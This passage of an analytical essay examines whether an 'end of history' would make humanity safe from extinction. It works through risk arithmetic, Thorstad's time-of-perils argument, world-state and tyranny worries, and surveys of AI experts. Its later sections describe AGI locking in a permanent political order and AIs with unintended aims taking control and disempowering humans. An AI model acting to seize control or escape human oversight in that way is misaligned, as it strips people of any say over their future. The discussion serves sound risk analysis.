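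Asked about Neanderthals, Fukuyama said they posed "a real problem". He thought it would be terrible to tear their babies from their mothers' arms, but they might lack the ability to make political choices, and would then have only some human rights. He fears that genetic engineering could divide living people in a similar way. In the Middle Ages, he says, aristocrats ate better than the poor and grew taller, and the visible difference made political inequality seem natural. If rich parents could buy their children better genes, their descendants might demand better rights. Liberal democracy assumes that people are equal, so it would lose its foundation, and the struggle over who counts as an equal would begin again.

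The outcome Fukuyama fears in *Our Posthuman Future* could happen with hardly anyone dying, and is closer to normative extinction than to a pandemic. He was not estimating humanity's chance of survival, so his forecast of a posthuman history is not evidence that humanity will survive. The forecast does suggest one new danger, since groups that no longer recognised each other as equals would have a motive to fight and could use biotechnology as a weapon.

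Walker suggested that only technologies that alter human nature would keep history going. Fukuyama corrected him, saying that technology in general drives history, so history can't end unless technological development ends. In the nineteenth century, large factories concentrated power and strengthened central governments. The Internet spread power out, in his view so thoroughly that citizens no longer agree on basic facts.

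If this is right, whatever keeps history open also keeps producing new dangers. People in 1989 could not edit a virus's genes as cheaply and precisely as people can now, and people in 2060 will presumably be able to do things nobody has thought of yet. If technology stopped developing, history could end and new weapons would stop appearing. But the chapter on catastrophe explains why that is unlikely: states that fear their neighbours keep inventing. So a reader who accepts both the 1992 argument and the later correction should expect neither politics nor the dangers to settle down.

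The total danger won't necessarily grow, because laboratories that could create new threats also produce vaccines, and the rockets that carry warheads can also push an asteroid off course. A permanent halt to technological progress would leave the existing weapons in place and prevent people from inventing defences against them. It follows from Fukuyama's argument that the risk will keep changing, which makes any promise of lasting safety doubtful.

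Fukuyama is cautious about where AI fits in. He compares predicting its effects to asking Thomas Edison what people would do with electricity over the next hundred years. But he told Walker that he expects people to let machines make life-and-death decisions about human beings. In 2025 he wrote that learning more about AI had made him more aware of its dangers. The opening of that essay, in RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), mentions deepfakes, raided bank accounts and cyber-attacks on basic infrastructure. In *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, a podcast episode that grew out of a blog post, he also discusses AI's existential threat and the worry that people will delegate too much authority to machines. He now thinks AI might end humanity, which is consistent with his thesis about the end of history.

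### Putting numbers on the journey

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which people face once. Ord calls step risks transition risks. A family living under an unstable cliff faces a state risk, which grows with every year they stay. If their only way out is across a frozen lake, the crossing is a transition risk. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk because each year brings another chance of war. Switching on the first superintelligent machine might be a transition risk, if humanity would be safe from it once the first few months had gone well.

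Someone who believes in a post-historical future usually has to accept some risk that the world won't last until the transition and some risk that it won't get through it. The numbers below are illustrative inputs, not estimates.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year for the next 100 years, and a decisive transition then carries a single 5 per cent risk. The chance of surviving each year is 0.998, so the chance of surviving all 100 is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 0.819. The chance of also surviving the transition is 0.819 times 0.95, or about 0.778. The chance of extinction is therefore about 22 per cent, even if every surviving path leads to a post-historical future.

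Now suppose the post-historical future is very safe but not perfectly safe, with an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that period is about 0.905. Multiplying again gives 0.704, so the total chance of extinction is about 30 per cent. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imagined worlds.

| Stage | Worlds at the start | Worlds that go extinct | Worlds that remain |
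|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years at 0.2 per cent a year | 1,000 | 181 | 819 |
| A transition with a 5 per cent risk | 819 | 41 | 778 |
| 10,000 years at 1 in 100,000 a year | 778 | 74 | 704 |

Marta can believe that history will certainly end if humanity lasts long enough, and still expect humanity to go extinct first in 222 of the 1,000 worlds. Her certainty applies only to the other 778, where humanity survives until history ends.

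In the last row, the yearly risk is 200 times smaller than before the transition but lasts 100 times as long, so it still destroys nearly one in ten of the worlds that had apparently reached safety. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that all natural hazards together carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The figure in the example is ten times higher, which allows for some added risk from old weapons or from the occasional person who turns destructive out of boredom.

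The result depends on the inputs and on how sure anyone is of them. If Marta thinks the yearly risk during the first century is equally likely to be zero or 0.4 per cent, the average is still 0.2 per cent, but the chance of extinction that century falls from about 18 per cent to about 17 per cent. This is because, in the dangerous case, much of the later risk falls on worlds where humanity is already extinct. The difference is small here, but it grows as the period gets longer.

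The chance of extinction also depends on when the transition happens. If it came after 50 years instead of 100 and was no more dangerous, the total risk of extinction by the end of the transition would fall from 22 to about 14 per cent. But if haste raised the risk of the transition itself from 5 to 20 per cent, the total would rise to about 28 per cent. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer. Suppose the transition could happen today with a 5 per cent risk, and that safety research would cut this risk by a tenth each year. It would then be worth waiting about nine years, until the risk had fallen just below 2 per cent. After that, another year of waiting would add more risk than the research removed.

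These calculations leave out the effect of the expectation itself. Kant thought that philosophers might hasten the goal of history by writing about it, and a government that believes in lasting peace may well try harder to achieve it. But people who are sure that humanity will reach the end of history safely may not bother with precautions. Fukuyama told Prospect that people won't mobilise against an authoritarian movement if they think its victory is inevitable, so they have to assume that they can push history in a different direction. Believing that their own success is inevitable might weaken their efforts just as much.

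The effect could be large in either direction. If hope led people to halve the yearly risk during the first century, to 0.1 per cent, the chance of extinction by the end of the transition would be about 14 per cent. If complacency raised the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the chance would be about 30 per cent, an increase as large as 10,000 additional years of post-historical life would bring. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on exactly what people expect. Similarly, a patient has more reason to take his tablets if his doctor says he will recover by taking them than if she says only that he will recover.

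### Cowen, Alexander and moving history

Some people are reassured by the opposite thought, that nobody knows where history is going. The economist Tyler Cowen argued this in his blog post "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history" in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that most Americans had spent their whole lives in a bubble outside history, because American power had kept them fairly safe and technology had not changed their world radically. AI would change it radically and return them to what he called "moving" history, which hardly anyone was prepared for. He used "history" to mean great upheavals in general, a looser sense than Fukuyama's or Kojève's.

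Cowen compared AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also helped to bring about wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time could have predicted any of this, and Cowen would still choose to have the press. He concluded that we should be radically agnostic about AI and treat every specific scenario, including extinction, as a remote possibility. He thought that people who keep arguing about the distant future tend to talk themselves into pessimism because it is much easier to describe how everything might go wrong than how it might all work out.

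The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in "MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", whose title refers to Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy, as he describes it, is to conclude that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens intended, but that would not be a reason to relax.

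Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a bad outcome improbable. Cowen's claim about specific scenarios is true, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and 200 of them contain no people, the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, even though each future is remote and nobody can say which of the 200 is most likely. Insurers reason the same way when they expect some houses in a city to burn down this year without knowing which ones or how the fires will start.

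Alexander's argument is weaker when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. The aliens might kill everyone, enslave everyone or trade with people, and these outcomes can't each have a probability of 50 per cent. The number depends on how one divides up the possibilities, so total ignorance supports neither a high probability of extinction nor a low one. Any estimate needs evidence about the particular case. Alexander himself put the existential risk from AI at 33 per cent, and added that in most futures humanity would survive and Cowen could tease him for having worried.

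Cowen could argue that people feared many earlier technologies and none of them killed everyone. That would be a real argument, though survivors could hardly have observed anything else, and he would no longer be agnostic if he made it. He also had an answer to people who would refuse to board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He thought staying on the ground was not an option, because the period of calm was going to end whatever anyone did. In terms of state and transition risk, refusing the transition leaves humanity exposed to the yearly danger. That is a serious consideration, but weighing it against the danger of the transition requires rough estimates of both.

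In the same post, Cowen said he favoured constructive work on aligning AI with human purposes and had helped to fund some of it. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with his advice not to be impressed by the risk. Many remote possibilities receive no funding, so he must have had some reason to think this one deserved it.

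## Does preventing extinction matter more if a safe age follows?

Marta tells her friend not to worry about extinction because a peaceful future is coming. If she is right that it will be safe, he has a reason to try harder to prevent extinction now, because more would be lost if humanity died out before reaching it. The strength of that reason depends on how safe the future would be and how soon the safety would begin. It also matters what would keep people safe, since some proposals involve a government that Marta and her friend might both dread.

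### Why a long future requires the risk to fall

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 80 million of lasting a hundred. So anyone who accepts Ord's estimate and hopes for a long future must hope the risk falls. Ord calls this goal existential security, a condition in which the risk is low and stays low.

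The period before that is often called the time of perils, a phrase from Carl Sagan. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves. Some limit how they use their discoveries and survive, while others perish. Applied to humanity, the hypothesis is that the risk is high now and will become very low if people survive the next few centuries.

Ord argues that the dangerous period can't last long, because humanity will either bring the risk down or be destroyed. He is right that the period will be short, but his argument gives no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

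### What a century of caution is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this fall in risk. He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction in each century is also the same, *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

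*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With an extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, while the risk in each later century stays at 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 worlds, 20 that would have gone extinct survive this century. Each of them gains the present century and, on average, four more. That makes 100 extra centuries across the 1,000 worlds, or 0.1*v* per world.

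If the risk had been 2 per cent to begin with, the same proportional cut would have saved only two worlds. But each of those could expect 50 centuries instead of five, so the total would again be 100. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* saves a share *f* × *r* of worlds, and survival is worth *v*/*r* to each:

gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out of the calculation, so even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. That is billions of lives, which is a great deal, but it is much less than people usually mean when they say that the whole future is at stake.

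A safe age changes the result. Suppose the risk falls to *s* per century as soon as this century is over. Each world that survives can then expect *v*/*s*, so

gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*s*

If *s* is 0.1 per cent, each of the 20 extra worlds gains 1,000 centuries instead of five, and the same cut is worth 20*v* instead of 0.1*v*. The present risk also no longer cancels out. If it were 2 per cent instead of 20, the cut would be worth only 2*v*. Someone who thinks the present is dangerous therefore has more reason to reduce the danger, but only if safety follows.

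The timing of the fall in risk matters as much as its size. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century until the time of perils ends. The first column of results follows from the formula above, and the others are Thorstad's.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
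|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1 per cent | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01 per cent | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot on surviving Saturday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does on Saturday, so he might do better to enjoy the day.

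The problem remains even if the future grows more valuable. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times as much, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.5*v* when every century carries a 20 per cent risk. It is worth 50*v* when every century carries a 0.2 per cent risk, because people are more likely to survive to enjoy the growth. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) connects this to an older idea in economics, that people who may die have a reason to discount the future even if they are not impatient. The possibility of extinction gives everyone such a reason, and so can weaken the incentive to prevent it.

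So Marta's forecast should make her friend more concerned about this century, provided that the future she forecasts is safe. The formula has no term for the end of history. A quarrelsome world would add a lot if its risk of extinction were very low, while uploads who agree about everything would add little if they ran on fragile computers. The gain also depends on what the safe age is like, which a later section discusses. If that age contained nothing of value, each world that survived would gain only the present century, and the cut would be worth 0.02*v*.

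### Is there any reason to expect such a fall?

To get from 0.1*v* to 20*v*, the risk has to become 200 times smaller within a century. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this. Pessimists usually say that the risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise.

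Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and suggests that it may yet acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Political systems could become more patient, for example by appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were. As for unity, China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people. A government that united everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government has now, and so less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk.

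His argument about unity overlooks that a single world state would have no foreign enemy to frighten it into building weapons. Two neighbours who keep loaded guns because they fear each other would be safer as one household, even if neither came to value life more. How far unity would reduce the risk depends on how much of the risk comes from rivalry, and we can't infer that from the number of people the government represents.

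Other people hope to find safety in space. A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit Earth and Mars in the same year, but natural disasters make up so little of Ord's one in six that removing them would hardly change it. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence able to control the Earth. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that not every settlement needs to survive. If there were enough of them, some might cut off all communication or give up modern technology, and only a few would have to last for humanity to have a long future. People could eventually have many isolated settlements, but not soon, and the table shows how quickly the gain shrinks when safety comes late.

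*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. The probability matters because preventing extinction gains far more if a safe age follows. Suppose Marta's friend thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. The expected value of his cut is 0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v*, or about 2.1*v*. That is far less than the 20*v* he would expect if he were sure of a safe age, but about twenty times the 0.1*v* he would expect if he were sure that none was coming. If he puts the chance at one in 1,000, the expected value is only about 0.12*v*.

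Thorstad therefore makes a good case against assuming that a safe age will come. But to make the possibility irrelevant, he would need to show that such a fall in risk is extremely unlikely, and the weakness of three arguments for it isn't enough to establish that.

### Safety as a luxury

Economists have proposed a way the risk might fall without anyone becoming wiser. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe a society in which new technology makes people richer but also makes the world more dangerous. At any time the society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for instance by banning a risky production method or paying for early detection of pandemics.

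When people are poor, they want food and heating and give up little for safety. As they grow richer, extra income matters less to them and they have a better life to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend more and more on safety. The risk rises for a time and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some economists think pollution follows a similar curve. The fall in risk doesn't require much concern for the distant future, because even a fairly impatient government would want to protect a rich population.

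The result depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling people's consumption cuts the value they get from another pound by more than half. If the value falls more slowly, people keep taking too many risks to consume more, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

In one simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent of its value each year, so it takes more than a thousand years to reach 0.1 per cent *per century*. This time of perils is much longer than the one that produced 20*v*. But the present century is less dangerous than in that example, and the risk never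 stops falling, so humanity still has a good chance of a very long future.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version for treating consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists worry about technology. The 2024 version answers that complaint by having technology make the world more dangerous directly. His other doubts are harder to answer. He points out that some kinds of safety can't be bought at present. No amount of labour will stop a large asteroid without new technology to deflect it, and people could also use that technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a society can always reduce the risk by keeping its consumption at the old level and spending the extra wealth on safety. If it can't, it must either keep getting poorer or accept that a catastrophe will happen.

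Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy, given how impatient those governments are. Yet each country would rather let others pay for safety that everyone enjoys, and the two cite work arguing that present policy is far from the best. Their model shows how a safe age *could* arrive, and it answers the objection that one would require a miraculous improvement in human character. But it gives much less reason to expect actual governments to bring one about. In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if economic growth adds enough to the danger and research yields less and less.

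The model also gives a reason against stopping technology altogether. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, the yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would probably go on to repeat the nuclear stand-offs and dangerous experiments of the past century, as in Bostrom's pattern of recurrent collapse. Freezing technology at today's level would leave existing weapons in place. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their conclusions are less definite where the danger comes from introducing a new technology rather than from living with it. They also say that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies.

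### A world state as protection

Creating a safe age would be worth far more than cutting one century's risk. In the earlier example, the future is worth 4*v* if the risk stays at 20 per cent. If it falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, the future is worth 800*v*. Raising the chance that safety will follow by one percentage point is therefore worth about 8*v*, eighty times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth in a world that stays dangerous. Someone who cares about these numbers should take a strong interest in politics, because few things besides a lasting political order could keep the risk so low for so long.

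Kojève's universal and homogeneous state is one candidate, although he proposed it for another reason. It is universal because it includes everybody, and homogeneous because it has no higher or lower classes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the state recognises its citizens as equals through law. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz note that Kojève never settles whether its economy would be capitalist or socialist, though in his book on law it resembles a liberal state that protects individual rights. Moore (2024), in *Kojève and the Problem of Completion*, finds that he also wavered on whether such a state was real or even possible.

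If it did exist, it would remove the main motives for arms races and civil wars. But equality would not satisfy everyone. If one person in a million still wanted to kill as many people as possible, a world of ten billion would contain 10,000 of them. Whether this mattered would depend on what weapons they could get.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain. If physicists had found a way to make an equally powerful bomb from household objects, Bostrom argues, some angry or deranged person would soon have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

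Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, nothing reliably stops states from harming one another, and people have many different motives. Bostrom thinks humanity might need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance to be safe from every kind of black ball. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, so that computers could detect somebody building a weapon and alert the police.

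He defines "devastation" as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a comparable economic collapse, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction remained unlikely. He doesn't claim to know that it is true, and he discusses the danger that the surveillance he describes could support a tyranny. Still, the hypothesis explains what Kojève's state is missing. Equal recognition gives most people no reason to attack each other, but if anyone could make a bomb in a kitchen, the few who still wanted to attack could cause devastation.

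The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had supervised Kojève's dissertation in Heidelberg, wrote about two threats in his 1958 book on the atom bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. The bomb could end human life, and totalitarianism could take away the freedom that made life worth living. He thought people had to face both threats together, and worried that those who thought only about one would bring about the other.

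Jaspers didn't trust a world state to solve this, because no one could resist whoever controlled all the world's weapons. In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), he had preferred a world order, in which states agree to limit their own sovereignty, to a world empire, which keeps the peace by force from a single centre. But states can break such an agreement, and Jaspers thought treaties would fail unless people also changed morally. His view is therefore close to Ord's hope for wisdom, and it raises Thorstad's question about where that wisdom would come from.

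### The last tyrant

In 1948 the political philosopher Leo Strauss, a friend of Kojève's, published *On Tyranny*, a study of an ancient dialogue in which a poet advises a tyrant. Kojève answered with an essay defending the universal state, and Strauss replied in a restatement published in French in 1954. Strauss thought the state Kojève described would have a ruler and would destroy what was human about the people in it.

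Kojève supposed that wisdom would become common at the end of history, but Strauss considered this very unlikely. If most people did not become wise, someone would have to govern them, and he would be a tyrant. Philosophers had survived earlier tyrants by hiding their opinions or moving to another country. The last tyrant would rule every country, and modern technology would help him find anyone who still thought for himself. He would also claim to be wise, so he would treat disagreement as a sign of error or disloyalty. Strauss concluded that Kojève's state would end philosophy on Earth.

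This should worry people who care about extinction as well as those who care about philosophy. A ruler who can't bear to be contradicted will not hear that his laboratories are unsafe. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the government blamed contaminated meat for years. Foreign scientists and governments kept asking questions, but under a universal tyranny there would be no one outside the state to do so.

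Strauss also predicted that there would always be some people who could not accept a world without great deeds and would revolt against it, even if they had nothing to put in its place. Their revolt might be the only noble act left, and if it succeeded, history would start again. Strauss knew that history might then lead back to the same universal state, but he didn't think this made the revolt pointless, since people enjoy spring even though they know winter will return.

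The comparison with spring leaves out the risk that a restarted history would end humanity. As Fukuyama warned, people would still have modern weapons. Someone could still join Strauss's rebels if the alternative was bad enough, but they would be accepting that risk on behalf of everyone else.

Kojève answered in a letter of September 1950 that the ruler of the final state would become an administrator, a part in a machine that automata had made for automata. The satisfied would occupy themselves with sport, art and sex, and the state would lock up the dissatisfied as though they were ill. The reply may be partly a joke, but it weakens his case. If the final state needs asylums for people who do not want to live in it, then equal recognition doesn't satisfy everybody, and the state is safe partly because it confines those people.

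### Peter Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

The investor Peter Thiel thinks that fear of extinction could lead people into a world tyranny. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he discussed the Antichrist, the ruler who in Christian tradition takes power over the world before its end. Thiel had long wondered how one man could persuade everyone to obey him. His answer was that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and offer to keep people safe from them by regulating science. Thiel rephrases the early nuclear age slogan "one world or none" as a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon, and he wants to avoid both.

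The idea appears earlier in the work of the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, on whom Kojève wrote his dissertation. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz describe a 1900 story in which Solovyov gives history two possible endings. In one, a secular idea of peace unites humanity, which is the victory of the Antichrist because human beings have put themselves in God's place. In the other, peace comes when people everywhere accept the kingdom of God. Kojève spent much of his life defending something very like the first ending, although one might have expected a young scholar who knew the story to distrust it.

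Thiel's point is worth taking seriously even if one doesn't believe in the Antichrist. Governments have often used emergencies to acquire powers that they were slow to give back, and few emergencies could be bigger than the possible death of everyone. A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Ord calls it a "world in chains", and the newsletter post *AI acceleration* compares it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without an end. If a world government removed a 20 per cent risk of extinction but had a 30 per cent chance of becoming such a tyranny, it would increase the total existential risk this century.

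Thiel has found a danger that anyone who accepts Ord's way of thinking should count, but it is no reason to stop worrying about extinction. The risk of extinction could be real even if people use it as a pretext for seizing power. People also do not usually respond to a shared danger by creating a world government. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most have joined a treaty banning biological weapons, though it has no system of inspection. So far, the world has more often cooperated too little on such dangers than too much.

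Douthat also objected that Thiel had invested heavily in AI, military technology and surveillance, which a world tyrant would find very useful. If Thiel fears such a tyrant, he should worry about these tools as well as the slogans. A tyrant who had them wouldn't need people to fear extinction, since he could frighten them with something else.

### How AI could make an order last

Tyrannies have usually ended because the tyrant grew old, his heirs wanted something different, officials stopped obeying, or a foreign army invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least the mental work that people do, could remove each of these causes.

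They first consider how a government could preserve its founders' aims. Laws and scriptures last for centuries, but each generation interprets them differently. A government with AGI could store a mind that understood those aims in detail. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors by comparing several copies, so the stored mind need never change. If an official a thousand years later was unsure what the founders would have wanted, he could start up the stored mind and ask it.

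The government would also need loyal servants. A human secret policeman may take a bribe or pity a prisoner, but an AI built to share the government's aims would have no such private motives, and other AIs could regularly check it against the stored original. The government could keep copies of itself in many places so that an earthquake or a fire would not destroy it. If it had disarmed all its rivals, it would have little to fear from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

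They describe what would be possible and do not predict that anybody will do it. Their argument assumes that people learn to build AIs that reliably have the intended aims. If nobody does, the danger comes from the AIs themselves, which the next section discusses. The founders would also need to agree among themselves or defeat whoever disagreed.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting one power in control of everything, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* treats this as a large gap in his case. Such control is the most direct way for the risk to fall 200-fold within a century. An institution that could pursue any goal for a million years could work to prevent extinction. It could also pursue the goals of Strauss's last tyrant, who would no longer die and whose officials would never join the revolt.

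The founders needn't lock in very much, though. They could use the same technology to preserve a constitution that protects free speech and allows people to change almost everything else. But they would still have to decide now which rights to make permanent, and earlier generations would have chosen badly. The American constitution protected the slave trade for twenty years and barred amendments to that clause until 1808. With AGI to enforce it, its framers could have made that protection permanent.

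### Can a safe world stay open?

The needs for safety and openness conflict only where they apply to the same choices. To prevent extinction, people have to rule out a few actions, such as releasing a virus that could kill everyone, but they don't have to settle who governs, how to share wealth or what a good life is. Two countries keep the last known stocks of smallpox virus in guarded laboratories, and both have changed governments and policies many times while continuing to guard the virus.

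How much control this takes depends on how easy it is to cause a catastrophe. If a weapon requires rare materials and a large factory, inspectors can watch the factories and leave everyone else alone. But if anyone could make it at home, inspectors would have to watch every home, and whoever ran the system would have nearly everything a tyrant needs. Bostrom's urn of possible inventions may or may not contain such a weapon. If it does, people might have to either give up a great deal of privacy or accept a high risk of catastrophe, and no constitution could remove that choice. They would have some reason to try to avoid inventing the weapon, by slowing research into the most dangerous techniques while speeding up work on defences.

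Openness has its own risks. Suppose the aim is to keep the risk at 0.1 per cent per century, and a world parliament holds an election every five years. Over the century's 20 elections, each must have less than a one in 20,000 chance of leading voters to abandon a vital safeguard with fatal results. No existing democracy could guarantee that. The founders could make the safeguards harder to repeal than other laws, as many constitutions do with basic rights, but a determined majority can usually find a way to remove them.

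The same arithmetic applies to a closed order, which is also worse at noticing its mistakes. Its first rulers will not have thought of every danger, since some will come from things not yet invented, and they need somebody to tell them when they are wrong. Kojève's theory makes this especially difficult. Lagerspetz and Roman-Lagerspetz explain that, for him, complete knowledge is possible only when the state recognises everyone as a possible source of knowledge, and that after this point nobody will find a new and valid argument. So although the theory gives a good reason to let a junior technician speak, it also gives her director a reason to ignore her when she says that the seals on the laboratory door have started to leak.

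A safe age would therefore be better if people went on disagreeing and sometimes removing those in charge, without being able to kill everyone in the process. Kojève thought some of this would end with history, so by his definition history would not be over. Marta might be disappointed that her uploads were still arguing about who should govern them, but her friend could have everything he wanted from a safe age, as long as none of the uploads had access to the virus.

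## If advanced AI left humans alive, how much would that change?

If nobody learns how to build AIs that reliably share their makers' aims, AIs with other aims might end up in control. Marta's friend assumes that these AIs would kill everyone. Marta thinks they might have no reason to, in which case he could stop worrying about extinction. But even if she is right, people might be disempowered, with no meaningful say over their future, possibly including whether they survive.

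### Survival, capacity and agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses three measures to describe what an AI disaster would leave behind. Biological survival is whether any humans are alive. Civilisational capacity is the knowledge, organisation and technology that people need to sustain or rebuild a civilisation. Human agency is people's practical ability to influence where civilisation goes, for instance by challenging a decision or replacing whoever made it. The table uses these measures to separate four outcomes.

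| Outcome | Are humans alive? | Could they sustain or rebuild a civilisation? | Do they have a real say over their future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Yes, though millions may have died | Yes, perhaps after a long time | Yes, or they can regain it |
| Irreversible collapse | Yes | No, and they never will | Perhaps, but they have few options |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps in comfort | Perhaps, though machines may run it | No, and they can't regain it |
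| Extinction | No | No | No |

Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another, though the outcomes can overlap. Suppose an AI shut down the world's banks, ports and power grids for a year. Billions of people in cities might starve, while a family herding goats in Mongolia carried on much as before. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the herders too.

The claim that disempowerment would be permanent also needs a separate argument, because people can sometimes take back control they have handed over. A city council that lets software run its traffic lights, for example, can still cancel the contract. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control.

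### What the surveys ask

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't separate these outcomes. The research group AI Impacts, which has run the survey since 2016, asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

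These figures can't show how likely the researchers think extinction is, because they combine it with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10 per cent may mean 9 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, but only about a tenth replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. The answers are also guesses about something that has never happened, so we can't use past cases to check whether they are well calibrated.

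Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their overall answer was about 10 per cent. This adds almost nothing to the evidence because, as he says, their answers probably reflect training data that includes the expert polls.

Individual warnings differ in the same way. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic said there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The same week Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Everyone could survive such a loss of control. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society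 (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

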